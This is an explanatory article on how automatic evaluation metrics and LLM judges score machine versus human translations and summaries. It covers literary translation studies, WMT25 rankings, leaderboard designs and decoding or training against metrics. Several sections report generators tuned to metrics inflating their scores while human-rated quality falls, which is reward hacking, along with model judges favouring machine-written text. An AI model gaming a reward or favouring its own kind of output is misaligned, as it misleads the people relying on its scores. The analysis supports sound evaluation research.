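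*How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) compared published human translations of literary paragraphs with the output of nine machine systems and found the variety that this explanation requires. The human translations shared the fewest words with the other versions, and their sentence structure was the least similar to the source text's.

Variety relative to a reference can't be the whole explanation, though, because Prism-src uses no reference and had the largest coefficients in both language pairs. It scores a translation by the probability a translation model assigns to it, given the source. Such a model will tend to assign higher probability to another machine's output than to a translator's unusual solution. So the bias can arise whenever a metric rewards similarity to a reference or high probability under a model.

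The same mechanism can make a metric underrate a strong generator, as when ROUGE scored GPT-3's summaries far below those of a system trained to imitate the references. A machine that writes in the expected way gains an advantage over human writers and over better machines that write differently.

The regression can't show this second effect, because it gives all generators the same $\beta_0$. Estimating a separate coefficient for each generator would show whether the metrics disadvantage the strongest ones. The data also come from one set of generators for each task, so the results are evidence of bias but not of drift. Kasai and colleagues nevertheless warn that such metrics may discourage developers from building generators that write more like people.

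### Literary translation

Literary translators often reword on purpose, so their work is a hard test for metrics. *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022) found that neither BLEU nor the newer metrics BLEURT and BLONDE could accurately distinguish human translations from Google Translate's.

Zhang, Zhao and Eger repeated the test with stronger systems and metrics. Their collection has 188 source paragraphs in four language pairs among English, German and Chinese. The table shows how often each method ranked the human translation above those of the leading systems, which included GPT-4o and DeepL. GEMBA-MQM prompts a language model, here GPT-4o mini, to list translation errors.

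| Method | Human translation preferred |
|---|---|
| Professional translators, rating from 0 to 6 | 94.4% |
| Students, choosing the best and worst | 82.1% |
| Students, marking errors with MQM | 42.7% |
| XCOMET-XXL | 21.3% |
| GEMBA-MQM with a prompt for literature | 9.6% |

GEMBA-MQM agreed better with the students' MQM scores than the other metrics did, so ordinary meta-evaluation would have recommended it. Yet it preferred the human translation less often than XCOMET-XXL did. The students' MQM scores were a poor standard for comparing human and machine translations, since the same students usually picked the human translation as best when they only had to choose the best and worst.

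Zhang and colleagues assumed that experienced translators outperform machines, and they judged each rating method partly by whether it rated the translators higher. This would be circular without the professionals' ratings, but only four translators provided them, for three of the four language pairs.

Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, instead recruited 15 ordinary readers who read a lot of fiction. The texts were the openings of 15 French, Polish and Japanese novels whose English translations came out in 2025 or 2026. For the machine versions, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 translated, reviewed and revised the text in a pipeline. For each book, two readers read about 8,000 words in both versions, then compared the versions again in passages of about 300 words.

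Readers preferred the human version in 522 of 772 passage comparisons, or 68%. After reading the whole excerpts, they preferred it in 19 of 30 cases, which could be due to chance. They could not reliably identify the machine's version, with only 17 of 30 final guesses right, so prejudice against AI is unlikely to explain the result.

On average, all the automatic methods scored the machine translations higher than the human ones. CometKiwi gave the machine translations 0.760 and the human translations 0.722. Its rank correlation with readers' preferences was –0.318, so it tended to give higher scores to the version that readers liked less. The reference-free version of MetricX also had negative correlations, between –0.08 and –0.22 depending on the length of text it scored.

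A much larger comparison, *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (Griebel and Underwood, 2026), hints at the cause. It scored paragraphs from 106 novels with CometKiwi and measured how natural each translation sounded, using a program trained to tell original English from translated English by grammar alone. Human translations were more often close to original English, and their CometKiwi scores varied more than those of machine translations.

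More natural paragraphs tended to score slightly lower on CometKiwi. The correlation was only –0.086 for paragraphs under 100 words and close to zero for longer ones, so naturalness can explain very little of the preference for machine text. Griebel and Underwood had no human ratings either, so it is unclear whether the more natural translations had lost some of the meaning.

*Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites a systematic review of literary translation by language models, in which seven studies reported both word-overlap metrics and the judgments of experts or readers. The metrics broadly agreed with the human judgments in only one of the seven.

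### Model judges and model-written text

Model judges can score machine translations higher than human ones, even though they don't have to compare a text with a reference and so might be expected to treat unusual human wording more fairly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argued that existing metrics overrate machine translation, and proposed LiTransProQA, in which a language model answers questions about a literary translation. When Ferstler and colleagues ran it with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the machine versions averaged 0.996 and the human versions 0.920.

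The translation pipeline partly explains that near-perfect score. It had used a modified version of LiTransProQA to decide which passages needed revision, so the machine versions had already passed a similar test. But CometKiwi and MetricX, which the pipeline did not use, also gave the machine versions better scores.

Researchers often attribute such results to self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models judging short stories strongly favoured their own, and that their scores did not correlate with the most subjective human scores. Conventional metrics did no better in that study, with correlations near zero on all 11 qualities that people rated.

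In the translation results, the judges seem to favour a kind of text that many machines produce, which is broader than self-preference in the strict sense. Gemini was judging text by Claude and GPT-5.4. In the study by Zhang, Zhao and Eger, GPT-4o mini ranked the larger GPT-4o first, but it also ranked Google Translate above the human translators.

One likely reason is that judges are better at checking accuracy than style. GEMBA-MQM's rank correlation with the students was 0.44 to 0.50 for accuracy errors, but only 0.15 to 0.30 for style. Professional translators told Zhang and colleagues that they sometimes leave something out or shift a meaning slightly to make a sentence work better. A judge that checks for departures from the source may count these choices as errors and pass a literal translation.

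Labels can also change a judge's verdict. In one exercise from *The human-authorship halo* (2025), AI models compared a science-fiction passage by the French writer Raymond Queneau with an AI rewrite.

| What the judges were told about the AI rewrite | Chose the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Nothing about who wrote it | 30 of 38 |
| An AI wrote it | 18 of 39 |
| A human wrote it | 33 of 39 |

The rewrite was the same each time, so the judges favoured both AI text and text labelled as human. This example is particularly clear and may not be typical, but it shows why a comparison of human and machine text should hide who wrote each text from model judges as well as from people.

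### Whether human text can still be the anchor

A simple test of a metric is whether it ranks human text above machine text. The test works only if the human text is better, which is no longer a safe assumption in general translation. In the 2025 WMT contest, the human translation reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and beat the other models in 14 pairs. A metric that ranked Gemini above the human translator would often have agreed with the raters.

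Literary texts were the easiest kind to translate in the contest. This is consistent with the studies of published novels, because the contest's English literary text was the first two chapters of an amateur story from Archive of Our Own, a fan-fiction site. Contest raters may also have missed some of what makes a human translation better, since they mostly worked by marking errors. When students in the literary study used that method, they often failed to prefer the professional's version.

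The regression by Kasai and colleagues compares texts with equal ratings, so it doesn't depend on human text being better. The ratings must be equally fair to both kinds of text, though, and even then noise in them can distort the result. Noise weakens the link between rating and score, so the regression corrects for only part of any difference in quality. If machine translations are actually better, some of their advantage ends up in $\beta_0$ and looks like bias. If human translations are better, the same error makes the metric's bias towards machines look smaller than it is.

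For literary fiction, published translations by professionals remain a useful standard if the test covers many books. Ferstler and colleagues found that readers preferred the machine version in 4% to 88% of passages, depending on the novel, and that the two readers of each book preferred the same version overall for only six of the 15 novels. The human lead may be larger in languages other than English. In a small follow-up with two books translated into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese, five readers preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passage comparisons.

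## Evidence from systems tuned to their metric

The pipeline that translated the novels had in effect been tuned to LiTransProQA, and leaderboards encourage the same tuning. Any team can run a published metric on its own drafts, and if the metric is fixed, the leaderboard will still use it when the team submits. That gives the team a reason to produce whatever scores highly, including translations that the metric overrates.

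This incentive existed in the 2025 WMT contest even though people decided the final ranking. AutoRank kept some systems out of the human rating, and Kocmi and colleagues used those systems' AutoRank places as their official results. Of the 36 teams, 11 reported using minimum Bayes risk decoding, one of the three tuning methods described below.

### Re-ranking

A generator can produce many translations of the same text if it samples words at random instead of always taking the most likely one. Re-ranking scores each candidate against the source with a reference-free metric and keeps the highest-scoring one, without retraining the generator.

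Kaze-MT, a Japanese–Chinese entry in the 2025 contest, sampled 512 candidates from ready-made Qwen models, scored them with three metrics (including versions of CometKiwi and MetricX), and kept the one with the best combined rank. The system ranked fourth on AutoRank but between eighth and 13th in the human evaluation.

Picking the candidate with the highest score inflates that score, even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose a metric's score is the true quality plus a random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. The best of 128 candidates will score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, but half of that lead will come from quality and half from lucky error. A second metric with independent errors would show only the half that comes from quality, while one with similar errors would also overstate the gain.

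In this simple model, quality still improves, but the score overstates the gain. Re-ranking makes translations worse only if the metric has a systematic weakness, such as giving high scores to fluent text with the wrong meaning.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding makes it possible to use a reference-based metric when there is no reference. It treats the generator's own candidates as stand-in references and picks the one that is closest to the others on average. With $n$ candidates $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and a metric $u$, the choice is

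$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u(y_i, y_j)$$

Comparing each of 128 candidate translations with the full set takes 16,384 comparisons, while re-ranking them takes 128 scores. The method assumes that a mistake in one candidate is unlikely to recur in the others, so the most typical translation should be safe. But if many candidates contain the same invented detail, each raises the average score of the others, and a metric that ignores the source cannot detect the error.

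Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give an example from Chinese. A customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with MetricX chose a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The human rater gave that translation ten penalty points for accuracy and gave the generator's ordinary translation none. MetricX gave the inaccurate version the better error score, 0.26 against 0.66.

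### Training with the metric as reward

Re-ranking and MBR decoding leave the generator as it was. Reinforcement learning changes it, so that it produces high-scoring text at the first attempt. Shy-hunyuan-MT, the 2025 entry of the Chinese company Tencent, used a common version called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The generator writes a group of translations of the same source, and a reward function scores them. Each translation's advantage is then

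$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes translations with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Rewards of 0.70, 0.74, 0.78 and 0.82 produce advantages of about –1.3, –0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The advantages would be the same if the rewards were ten times closer together, so differences too small to be meaningful can still affect training.

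*Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training a translation model with a reward that weighted BLEU at 0.2, XCOMET at 0.4, and a score from the language model DeepSeek at 0.4. The team then sampled five candidates per source and trained a second model, with the same reward, to select or merge them.

Tuning can also pass from one model to another. UvA-MT, another 2025 entry, trained on GPT-4o mini translations selected by a large CometKiwi model. In some languages its output scored higher on that CometKiwi model than the selected translations did, although UvA-MT did no re-ranking on the test set.

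### What happens to quality as the score rises

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton traced the general pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters and trained smaller proxy models on its judgments. Then they optimised a text generator against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When they picked the best of $n$ samples, the gold score fitted the curve

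$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of a standard measure of how far the output has moved from the original generator's (the KL divergence), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and any further optimisation does harm. For best-of-$n$ sampling $d$ grows slowly, from 1.96 with 128 samples to 2.29 with 512. Reinforcement learning can move a generator much further. But the judge in this experiment was itself a model, so it demonstrates the mechanism without showing where the peak lies for human readers.

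Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag used human readers. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro produce 128 candidate translations per sentence and compared selections tuned to a metric with greedy decoding, which takes the most likely next word at each step. The table shows average scores over 14 language pairs.

| Scored by | Greedy | MBR with MetricX | Re-ranking with CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.66 | 1.43 |
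| CometKiwi-23 XXL | 76.8 | 79.0 | 85.5 |
| XCOMET XXL | 82.3 | 85.5 | 86.6 |
| COMET-22 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 50.3 | 51.7 |
| BLEU | 26.4 | 18.1 | 19.9 |

Each method scored best on the metric it used, as expected. But scores on XCOMET, which neither method had used, also clearly improved. The usual safeguard had been to test with a different metric from the one used in tuning, but Kovacs and colleagues note that nobody had checked this safeguard against human ratings.

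The human evaluation used MQM ratings of 400 source texts in each of six language pairs, with the same rater scoring every version of a given text. Selecting translations by a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. In four cases it was significantly worse, including MBR decoding with MetricX for Chinese–English. Raters judged translations re-ranked with the reference-free version of MetricX to be worse than the greedy ones, yet the re-ranked translations scored higher on six other learned metrics. BLEU and chrF erred in the other direction, showing a much larger drop in quality than the raters found.

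Earlier studies had found that people preferred MBR translations. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR helped then by improving fluency, and that because modern language models are already fluent, it now mainly reduces accuracy. If so, a tuning method that once helped can become harmful as generators improve. However, the evidence comes from a single generator, and only one person rated each translation.

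Selecting by a mixture of metrics worked better. The best mixture averaged each candidate's rank over several metrics, and people rated the translations it chose significantly higher than those from greedy decoding. Metrics have different weaknesses, so a bad translation is less likely to rank highly on all of them.

### Shy-hunyuan-MT in the 2025 contest

When the WMT organisers published AutoRank's results in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), they warned that AutoRank might favour systems that used re-ranking or MBR decoding. They had included the judge-based GEMBA-ESA partly to reduce this bias, but some participants had used GEMBA-ESA itself as a reward.

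Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on AutoRank in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. The next table gives its place in the human ranking, which includes the human translation as an entry. A range means the ratings could not separate it from its neighbours. Scores are out of 100, except in the two MQM pairs, where closer to zero is better.

| Language pair | Human rank | Score | Best other machine |
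|---|---|---|---|
| English–Korean (MQM) | 1–3 | –2.5 | –2.7 |
| English–Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English–Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English–Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 2–3 | 91.8 | 92.9 |
| English–Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| English–Serbian | 2–4 | 92.2 | 94.2 |
| Japanese–Chinese (MQM) | 3–7 | –6.1 | –4.4 |
| English–Ukrainian | 4–5 | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| Czech–German | 4–7 | 87.2 | 90.7 |
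| English–Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English–Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English–Maasai | 6 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| English–Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 19 | 1.7 | 94.9 |

The organisers wrote in their summary that people rated the system considerably lower than the top systems. That is true for Japanese, Arabic, Icelandic and Estonian, but not for Korean or Chinese. With only 7 billion parameters, the system was strong for its size and won the category for small open models in ten language pairs, but AutoRank was wrong to rank it first in nearly every language pair.

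Kocmi and colleagues say the discrepancy may come from training on a large XCOMET model and on GEMBA with DeepSeek, both closely related to metrics in AutoRank. This can't explain every language pair, because AutoRank used only chrF++ for Maasai and still ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first, while people ranked it sixth.

Zheng and colleagues present AutoRank as their main result and treat high GEMBA scores as a sign of agreement with human preferences. They also say Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in all 31 of their language pairs, but their table gives it an AutoRank of 11.5 for Bhojpuri. That row gives it a chrF++ score of 40.6, whereas the preliminary ranking lists 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28.8 for Shy-hunyuan-MT.

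### Command A before and after tuning

No version of Shy-hunyuan-MT without the reinforcement learning took part, so the contest can't show how much using the metrics in training mattered. Cohere's Command A allows a closer comparison, because the organisers tested it as released and Cohere entered CommandA-WMT, a version with extra training on preferred translations, step-by-step reasoning and MBR decoding, mainly with MetricX. People rated both in eight language pairs. The table leaves out Maasai, where both scored below 2 out of 100. A lower AutoRank is better.

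| Language pair | AutoRank, released | AutoRank, tuned | People, released | People, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English–Korean (MQM) | 6.0 | 2.9 | –4.7 | –4.3 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

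AutoRank placed the tuned version of Command A above the original in every language pair compared. Human evaluators also ranked it higher in five pairs, although the two versions' rank ranges overlap in Italian and Korean. In Czech–German, the tuned version rose to second place on AutoRank, but people ranked it below the original. In Arabic, its human score was less than half the original's. Many systems lost points there for writing Modern Standard Arabic, so the most likely explanation is that tuning pushed Command A away from the Egyptian dialect and the metric scores did not reflect the loss. The two versions differed in training and reasoning as well as decoding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of MBR.

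Systems tuned on metrics can still rank well with human raters. Algharb combined reinforcement learning with MBR decoding, and human raters ranked it first for English–Chinese. Google's GemTrans, which was trained with metrics as rewards, tied for first in Italian, higher than its AutoRank position. Google had submitted the more creative of two versions, hoping people would prefer more natural text.

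### Averaging several metrics

Averaging five metrics failed in the preliminary ranking by Kocmi and colleagues, even though it should have made the weaknesses of any one metric hard to exploit. They had doubts in advance because learned metrics tend to agree with one another and teams might also have trained on model judges. The ranking's scores show how the average failed, and the table compares Shy-hunyuan-MT with the machine system that people liked best in two languages.

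| | Czech: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Czech: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Arabic: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Arabic: GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.388 | 0.265 |
| MetricX-24 | –5.5 | –6.2 | –5.7 | –7.8 |
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.633 | 0.658 | 0.534 |
| GEMBA-ESA, GPT-4.1 | 89.4 | 91.5 | 75.0 | 84.1 |
| GEMBA-ESA, Command A | 83.7 | 83.8 | 76.3 | 78.4 |
| People | 87.1 | 88.7 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

All three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher, including MetricX and CometKiwi, which were not part of its training reward. Both judges scored the other system higher, as people did. However, the Command A judge's margin in Czech was only 0.1 points, and GPT-4.1 was scoring its own translations in Arabic. A majority vote would have picked the same wrong winner as the average, by three metrics to two.

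Kovacs and colleagues' ratings also show how little averaging similar metrics can add. They measured how well each metric's scores agreed with human ratings of the same translations, most of which had been chosen using some metric. Averaging two versions of XCOMET with COMET-22 never raised the rank correlation by more than 0.014 over the best of the three, and lowered it for English–Hausa.

This is consistent with the success of mixtures in decoding. A team that optimises a mixture may produce better translations, because few bad ones rank highly on every metric. But a leaderboard that scores those translations with the same mixture, or with close relatives of it, will still exaggerate the improvement. Kovacs and colleagues found that mixtures did best on the metrics they contained. Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose reward also combined several scores, was a good system, but its rank was inflated.

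### Different remedies for tuning and drift

Metric drift can happen without anyone optimizing for the metric. Tuning a generator to the metric exploits the metric's mistakes, and can make its scores very inaccurate for a generator it used to score accurately. Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing the same generator with and without tuning, using the same input texts and the same raters. If a gap between metric scores and human ratings appears only after tuning, the generator's age can't be the cause.

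Tuning may be only part of the reason COMET-22 lost its 2022 lead over BLEU in the 2025 contest, since excluding the systems most likely to have been tuned did not restore that lead.

Keeping the metric secret until teams have submitted prevents them from tuning to it directly, but a secret metric trained on old ratings still goes out of date like any other. Retraining it on new ratings counters this, but teams can tune to the new version as soon as it is released. Rotating among metrics helps only if they make different mistakes. A hidden learned metric would probably have rewarded much of the same tuning that XCOMET did, while switching to BLEU would have penalised tuned systems too heavily. Kovacs and colleagues suggest training metrics on human ratings of tuned translations, but warn that this is expensive and may not carry over to other systems.

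Some developers have changed how they test their own systems. For *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere used the 2026 WMT test set, which came out after the model was finished and so could not have been in its training data. GPT-5.6 Sol scored adequacy and fluency without references. Cohere rejected XCOMET and MetricX because their scores no longer agree well with human ratings, a problem it also saw in its internal tests. The judge's fairness still depends on what developers optimise, and they are starting to optimise for judges' scores. Tencent's *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward in which a language model scores each translation for accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural fit. The first two are close to what Cohere's judge measures, so a leaderboard that used such a judge could have the same problem AutoRank had with XCOMET.

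WMT reduced the reward for tuning systems to automatic metrics. In March 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would rate every system, with no preselection by automatic metrics. WMT allowed exceptions for obviously broken systems and, if far too many entries arrived, for the weakest large or closed ones. It also decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking, so teams could not claim first place on AutoRank before the human ratings came out.

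## Billboards, which rank metrics as well as generators

WMT responded to tuning by having people rate every system. That is feasible for a yearly contest, but a leaderboard that takes entries all year still needs an automatic metric. Kasai and colleagues proposed the Billboard, which keeps the automatic ranking but lets the metric change. It ranks metrics as well as generators, and it orders the generators by whichever metric currently agrees best with expert ratings.

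### From submission to ranking

A team enters a generator by running it on the test set and uploading the outputs as a text file. Metric developers upload the program itself. The Billboard stores both and runs every metric on every generator's outputs, including those that arrive later. In WMT's metrics contest, by contrast, developers test their metrics on that year's translations, and anyone who wants to use the winner has to install it. Kasai and colleagues suggest this is why few translation papers adopt the new metrics.

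The Billboard scores each output with every metric, using the references and the source where required. It then computes the Pearson correlation between each metric's scores and the expert ratings of the same texts, and ranks the metrics by that correlation. It ranks the generators by their average score on the top metric, but readers can re-sort the table by any other metric.

To make metrics comparable, the Billboard reverses the sign of those on which lower is better. If a metric has no rule of its own for combining several references, the Billboard also scores the output against each one and keeps the highest score, so a good translation has to resemble only one of them.

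Besides the shortage of data points at system level, Kasai and colleagues had two reasons for comparing single texts. Rank correlations over whole generators penalize a metric for swapping two generators that are almost equally good, even though that is hardly an error. A metric that works on single texts can also help find human ratings that are probably wrong.

A new metric can change the ranking. Suppose experts have rated three texts each from generators A and B, and the board has only one metric, X. Two newer generators, C and D, have no ratings. Then someone submits metric Y.

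| | Expert rating | Metric X | Metric Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, text 1 | 90 | 40 | 80 |
| A, text 2 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| A, text 3 | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| B, text 1 | 80 | 35 | 70 |
| B, text 2 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| B, text 3 | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| **Correlation with experts** | | **0.37** | **0.89** |
| Average for A | 70 | 40 | 66.7 |
| Average for B | 60 | 30 | 53.3 |
| Average for C | no ratings | 38 | 57 |
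| Average for D | no ratings | 33 | 64 |

Under metric X, the order is A, C, D, B. Metric Y has the higher correlation, so it replaces X, and the order becomes A, D, C, B. The only evidence for ranking D above C comes from ratings of A and B. A real board has many more ratings (1,800 rated summaries, for example), but none of them are of a newly submitted generator's output.

### The ensemble metric

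Each Billboard also builds an ensemble metric, a weighted sum of the submitted metrics. With $s_{i,j,k}$ as metric $j$'s score for generator $i$ on text $k$, the ensemble predicts the expert rating $h_{i,k}$ as

$$\hat{h}_{i,k} = \sum_j w_j\, s_{i,j,k}$$

and chooses the weights that minimize

$$\sum_{i,k}\left(h_{i,k}-\hat{h}_{i,k}\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the absolute size of the weights. If including a metric would reduce the error by less than it would add to the penalty, the regression gives that metric a weight of exactly zero. It therefore tends to drop one of two metrics that carry nearly the same information. Kasai and colleagues standardized all the scores and tuned λ until three metrics remained. They wanted an ensemble that people could interpret and run elsewhere without installing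 a dozen programs, even if a larger one might have agreed slightly better with the experts.

An ensemble fitted to a set of ratings will naturally agree with those ratings. To estimate how well it would score a generator that nobody has rated, the researchers left out one generator's ratings, fitted the weights to the rest and used them to score the left-out generator. They repeated this for every generator and computed one correlation over all the held-out scores.

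### The four boards in January 2022

The table shows the boards on 10 January 2022. The numbers of rated entries include texts written by people, so the caption board has more rated entries than generators. RefCLIP-S is a version of CLIPScore that also uses reference captions.

| | Chinese–English | English–German | News summaries | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators on the board | 19 | 17 | 26 | 4 |
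| Entries with expert ratings | 10 | 10 | 18 | 5 |
| Metrics | 15 | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| Best single metric | COMET | COMET | COMET | RefCLIP-S |
| Its correlation | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Ensemble's correlation | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Top generator | Huoshan | Tohoku-AIP-NTT | Lead-3 | VinVL-large |

The ensemble clearly helped only on Chinese–English. Its weights there were 1.72 for the reference-free COMET-QE, 1.48 for COMET and 1.21 for BLEURT, a learned metric trained specifically for translations into English. Kasai and colleagues removed one metric at a time and refitted the weights. Removing either COMET or BLEURT left the correlation at 0.61, but removing COMET-QE lowered it to 0.57.

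COMET was the best single metric, yet the ensemble worked about as well without it, presumably because BLEURT also compares the translation with a reference and provides much of the same information. A metric's rank on the board therefore doesn't show how much it adds to the others. For English–German, removing any one of the three metrics raised the correlation from 0.51 to 0.52, so the third metric didn't help. For captions, each removal lowered the correlation by 0.01 to 0.03.

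On news summaries, the ensemble did much worse than COMET alone. Kasai and colleagues attribute this largely to one outlier that disproportionately affected the regressions, a version of the language model GPT-2 that had not been trained on the news collection. When they removed it, the ensemble beat COMET. The published weights, 2.85 for COMET, 0.26 for COMET-QE and 0.01 for BERTScore, make the ensemble almost a copy of COMET, but its low figure of 0.29 comes from the held-out fits, at least some of which must have behaved very differently.

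Removing GPT-2 fixes the figure, but the failure still matters because holding out each generator in turn imitates the arrival of a new one. One generator of an unusual type was enough to make the fitted weights unreliable, and generators of that type soon became common. Later in 2022, Goyal and colleagues found that people preferred summaries by GPT-3, which, like GPT-2, had not been trained on the collection.

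The rankings of generators also look more decisive than they are. Huoshan, which WMT lists as Volctrans, led the Chinese–English board with 78.85 points, while the sixth system had 78.74 and the last had 73.89. Kasai and colleagues list these scores without margins of error, so readers can't tell whether the order of the first six reflects more than chance.

### With only one reference

The boards test reference-based metrics under unusually good conditions, with several references for each input. Each Chinese sentence has two human translations, each English sentence has three (including a deliberate paraphrase of the other two), each photograph has five captions, and each article has ten summaries. Research papers on translation and summarization commonly use one reference.

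Kasai and colleagues therefore recomputed the correlations for translation and summaries with smaller sets of references. COMET was the best reference-based metric at every size, but with a single reference, COMET-QE, which uses no references, agreed with the experts better than COMET did. With more references, a good output is more likely to be close to at least one of them.

This gave anyone choosing a metric in 2022 a reason to doubt the usual practice of scoring against a single reference. But reference-free metrics are not always better. In the 2025 WMT contest, the reference-free CometKiwi-22 did worse than COMET-22 and BLEU at both levels.

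### New metrics, old ratings

A Billboard can replace its metric at any time, but the replacement is chosen using existing ratings. At least nine of the 19 Chinese–English generators had no expert ratings when the board opened, and each later submission adds another unrated generator. If the leading metric scores new generators' writing inaccurately, its correlation on the board doesn't change, because it is calculated only from older, rated texts.

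So a Billboard changes as metrics improve, but it can't detect metric drift unless someone adds ratings of new generators. With only the 2022 WMT ratings, for example, a Billboard would presumably still have ranked COMET-22 above BLEU in 2025, when the new ratings put BLEU ahead. Kasai and colleagues say that future work could improve crowdsourced ratings and use them to update the boards, but the published version relies on expert ratings from earlier studies.

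Metric developers can also overfit to fixed ratings. The Billboard tests its ensemble on held-out generators, but it ranks each submitted metric on all the ratings at once. A developer who trains a metric on those ratings, or tries many versions and submits the best, can reach the top with a metric that is no better at scoring other texts. As people submit more metrics, the top one is more likely to lead partly by luck.

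Choosing a metric by how well it scores single texts can also select one that is not the best for ranking generators. *MetaMetrics* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2024) lists Pearson correlations for the 2023 WMT contest, both for single texts (segment level) and for whole generators (system level). On Chinese–English, a reference-free version of MetricX had the highest segment-level correlation of the existing metrics, 0.652, and reached 0.877 at system level. GEMBA-MQM, a model judge, had only 0.449 at segment level but 0.991 at system level. A Billboard would have ranked the generators by MetricX, though an attentive reader could notice the problem from the system-level correlation.

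Lead-3, which simply copies the first three sentences of an article, came first on the summarization board. COMET ranked it above T5, BART and every other trained system. The human-written highlights published with the articles came tenth.

This isn't necessarily a mistake. The experts' score was a plain average of coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Sentences copied from a professional article are very likely to be fluent and consistent with it, and news articles usually begin with the main facts. Kasai and colleagues give no expert score for Lead-3, so they don't establish whether the experts would have agreed with COMET. Although COMET was the best metric on the board, its correlation of 0.41 means that it accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the ratings of single summaries, which is a weak basis for naming a winner.

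Changing the metric makes tuning riskier, because a team that trains its generator on today's leading metric may be ranked by a different one next year. This offered little protection against tuning in January 2022, when COMET led all three text boards and both COMET and COMET-QE were part of all three text ensembles. Tuning to COMET would probably still have improved a generator's ranking.

Kasai and colleagues filled the billboards with existing systems, some baselines of their own and metrics they had set up themselves, so the standings don't show whether outside developers were willing to take part. Their web page for the project lists only the 2022 conference paper, and it is unclear whether anyone kept the billboards up to date. The billboards did not end the field's attachment to its old metrics. Yang and colleagues, whose survey runs to 2025, describe "metric inertia" as one of three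 systemic problems in evaluating generated text.

### GEM, an earlier benchmark with a growing list of metrics

Ten months before the Billboard paper, *The GEM Benchmark* (Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues, 2021) proposed a "living benchmark", whose organizers would add new metrics as they appeared and replace solved tasks with harder ones. GEM (Generation, Evaluation and Metrics) began with 11 datasets in 18 languages, covering summarization, simplification, dialogue and turning tables and other data into text. It left out translation because WMT already held regular translation contests.

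GEM reports many metrics side by side and deliberately doesn't pick one to rank the generators. Its first results include four systems that turn a list of attributes into a description of a restaurant:

| | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, an older type of neural network | 46.9 | 0.252 |
| TGen | 46.0 | 0.412 |
| BART | 43.5 | 0.190 |
| T5 | 43.0 | 0.384 |

In GEM's table, the LSTM ranks first on BLEU and third on BLEURT, while T5 ranks last on BLEU and second on BLEURT. A leaderboard with only one of these metrics would hide the disagreement. But GEM's table doesn't help a reader choose between the systems, whereas a Billboard at least shows which metric has matched human ratings better so far.

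GEM was better prepared for change than the Billboard in two respects. Its organizers planned to score the final submissions with some unannounced metrics, so that teams could not tune to them. They also built test sets that change the input. Some replace the numbers in the data or add typing errors to the text, and others consist of news articles about Covid-19, which didn't exist when the original news datasets were collected. Such sets can show that a generator does well only on familiar inputs, but not whether the metric is still reliable.

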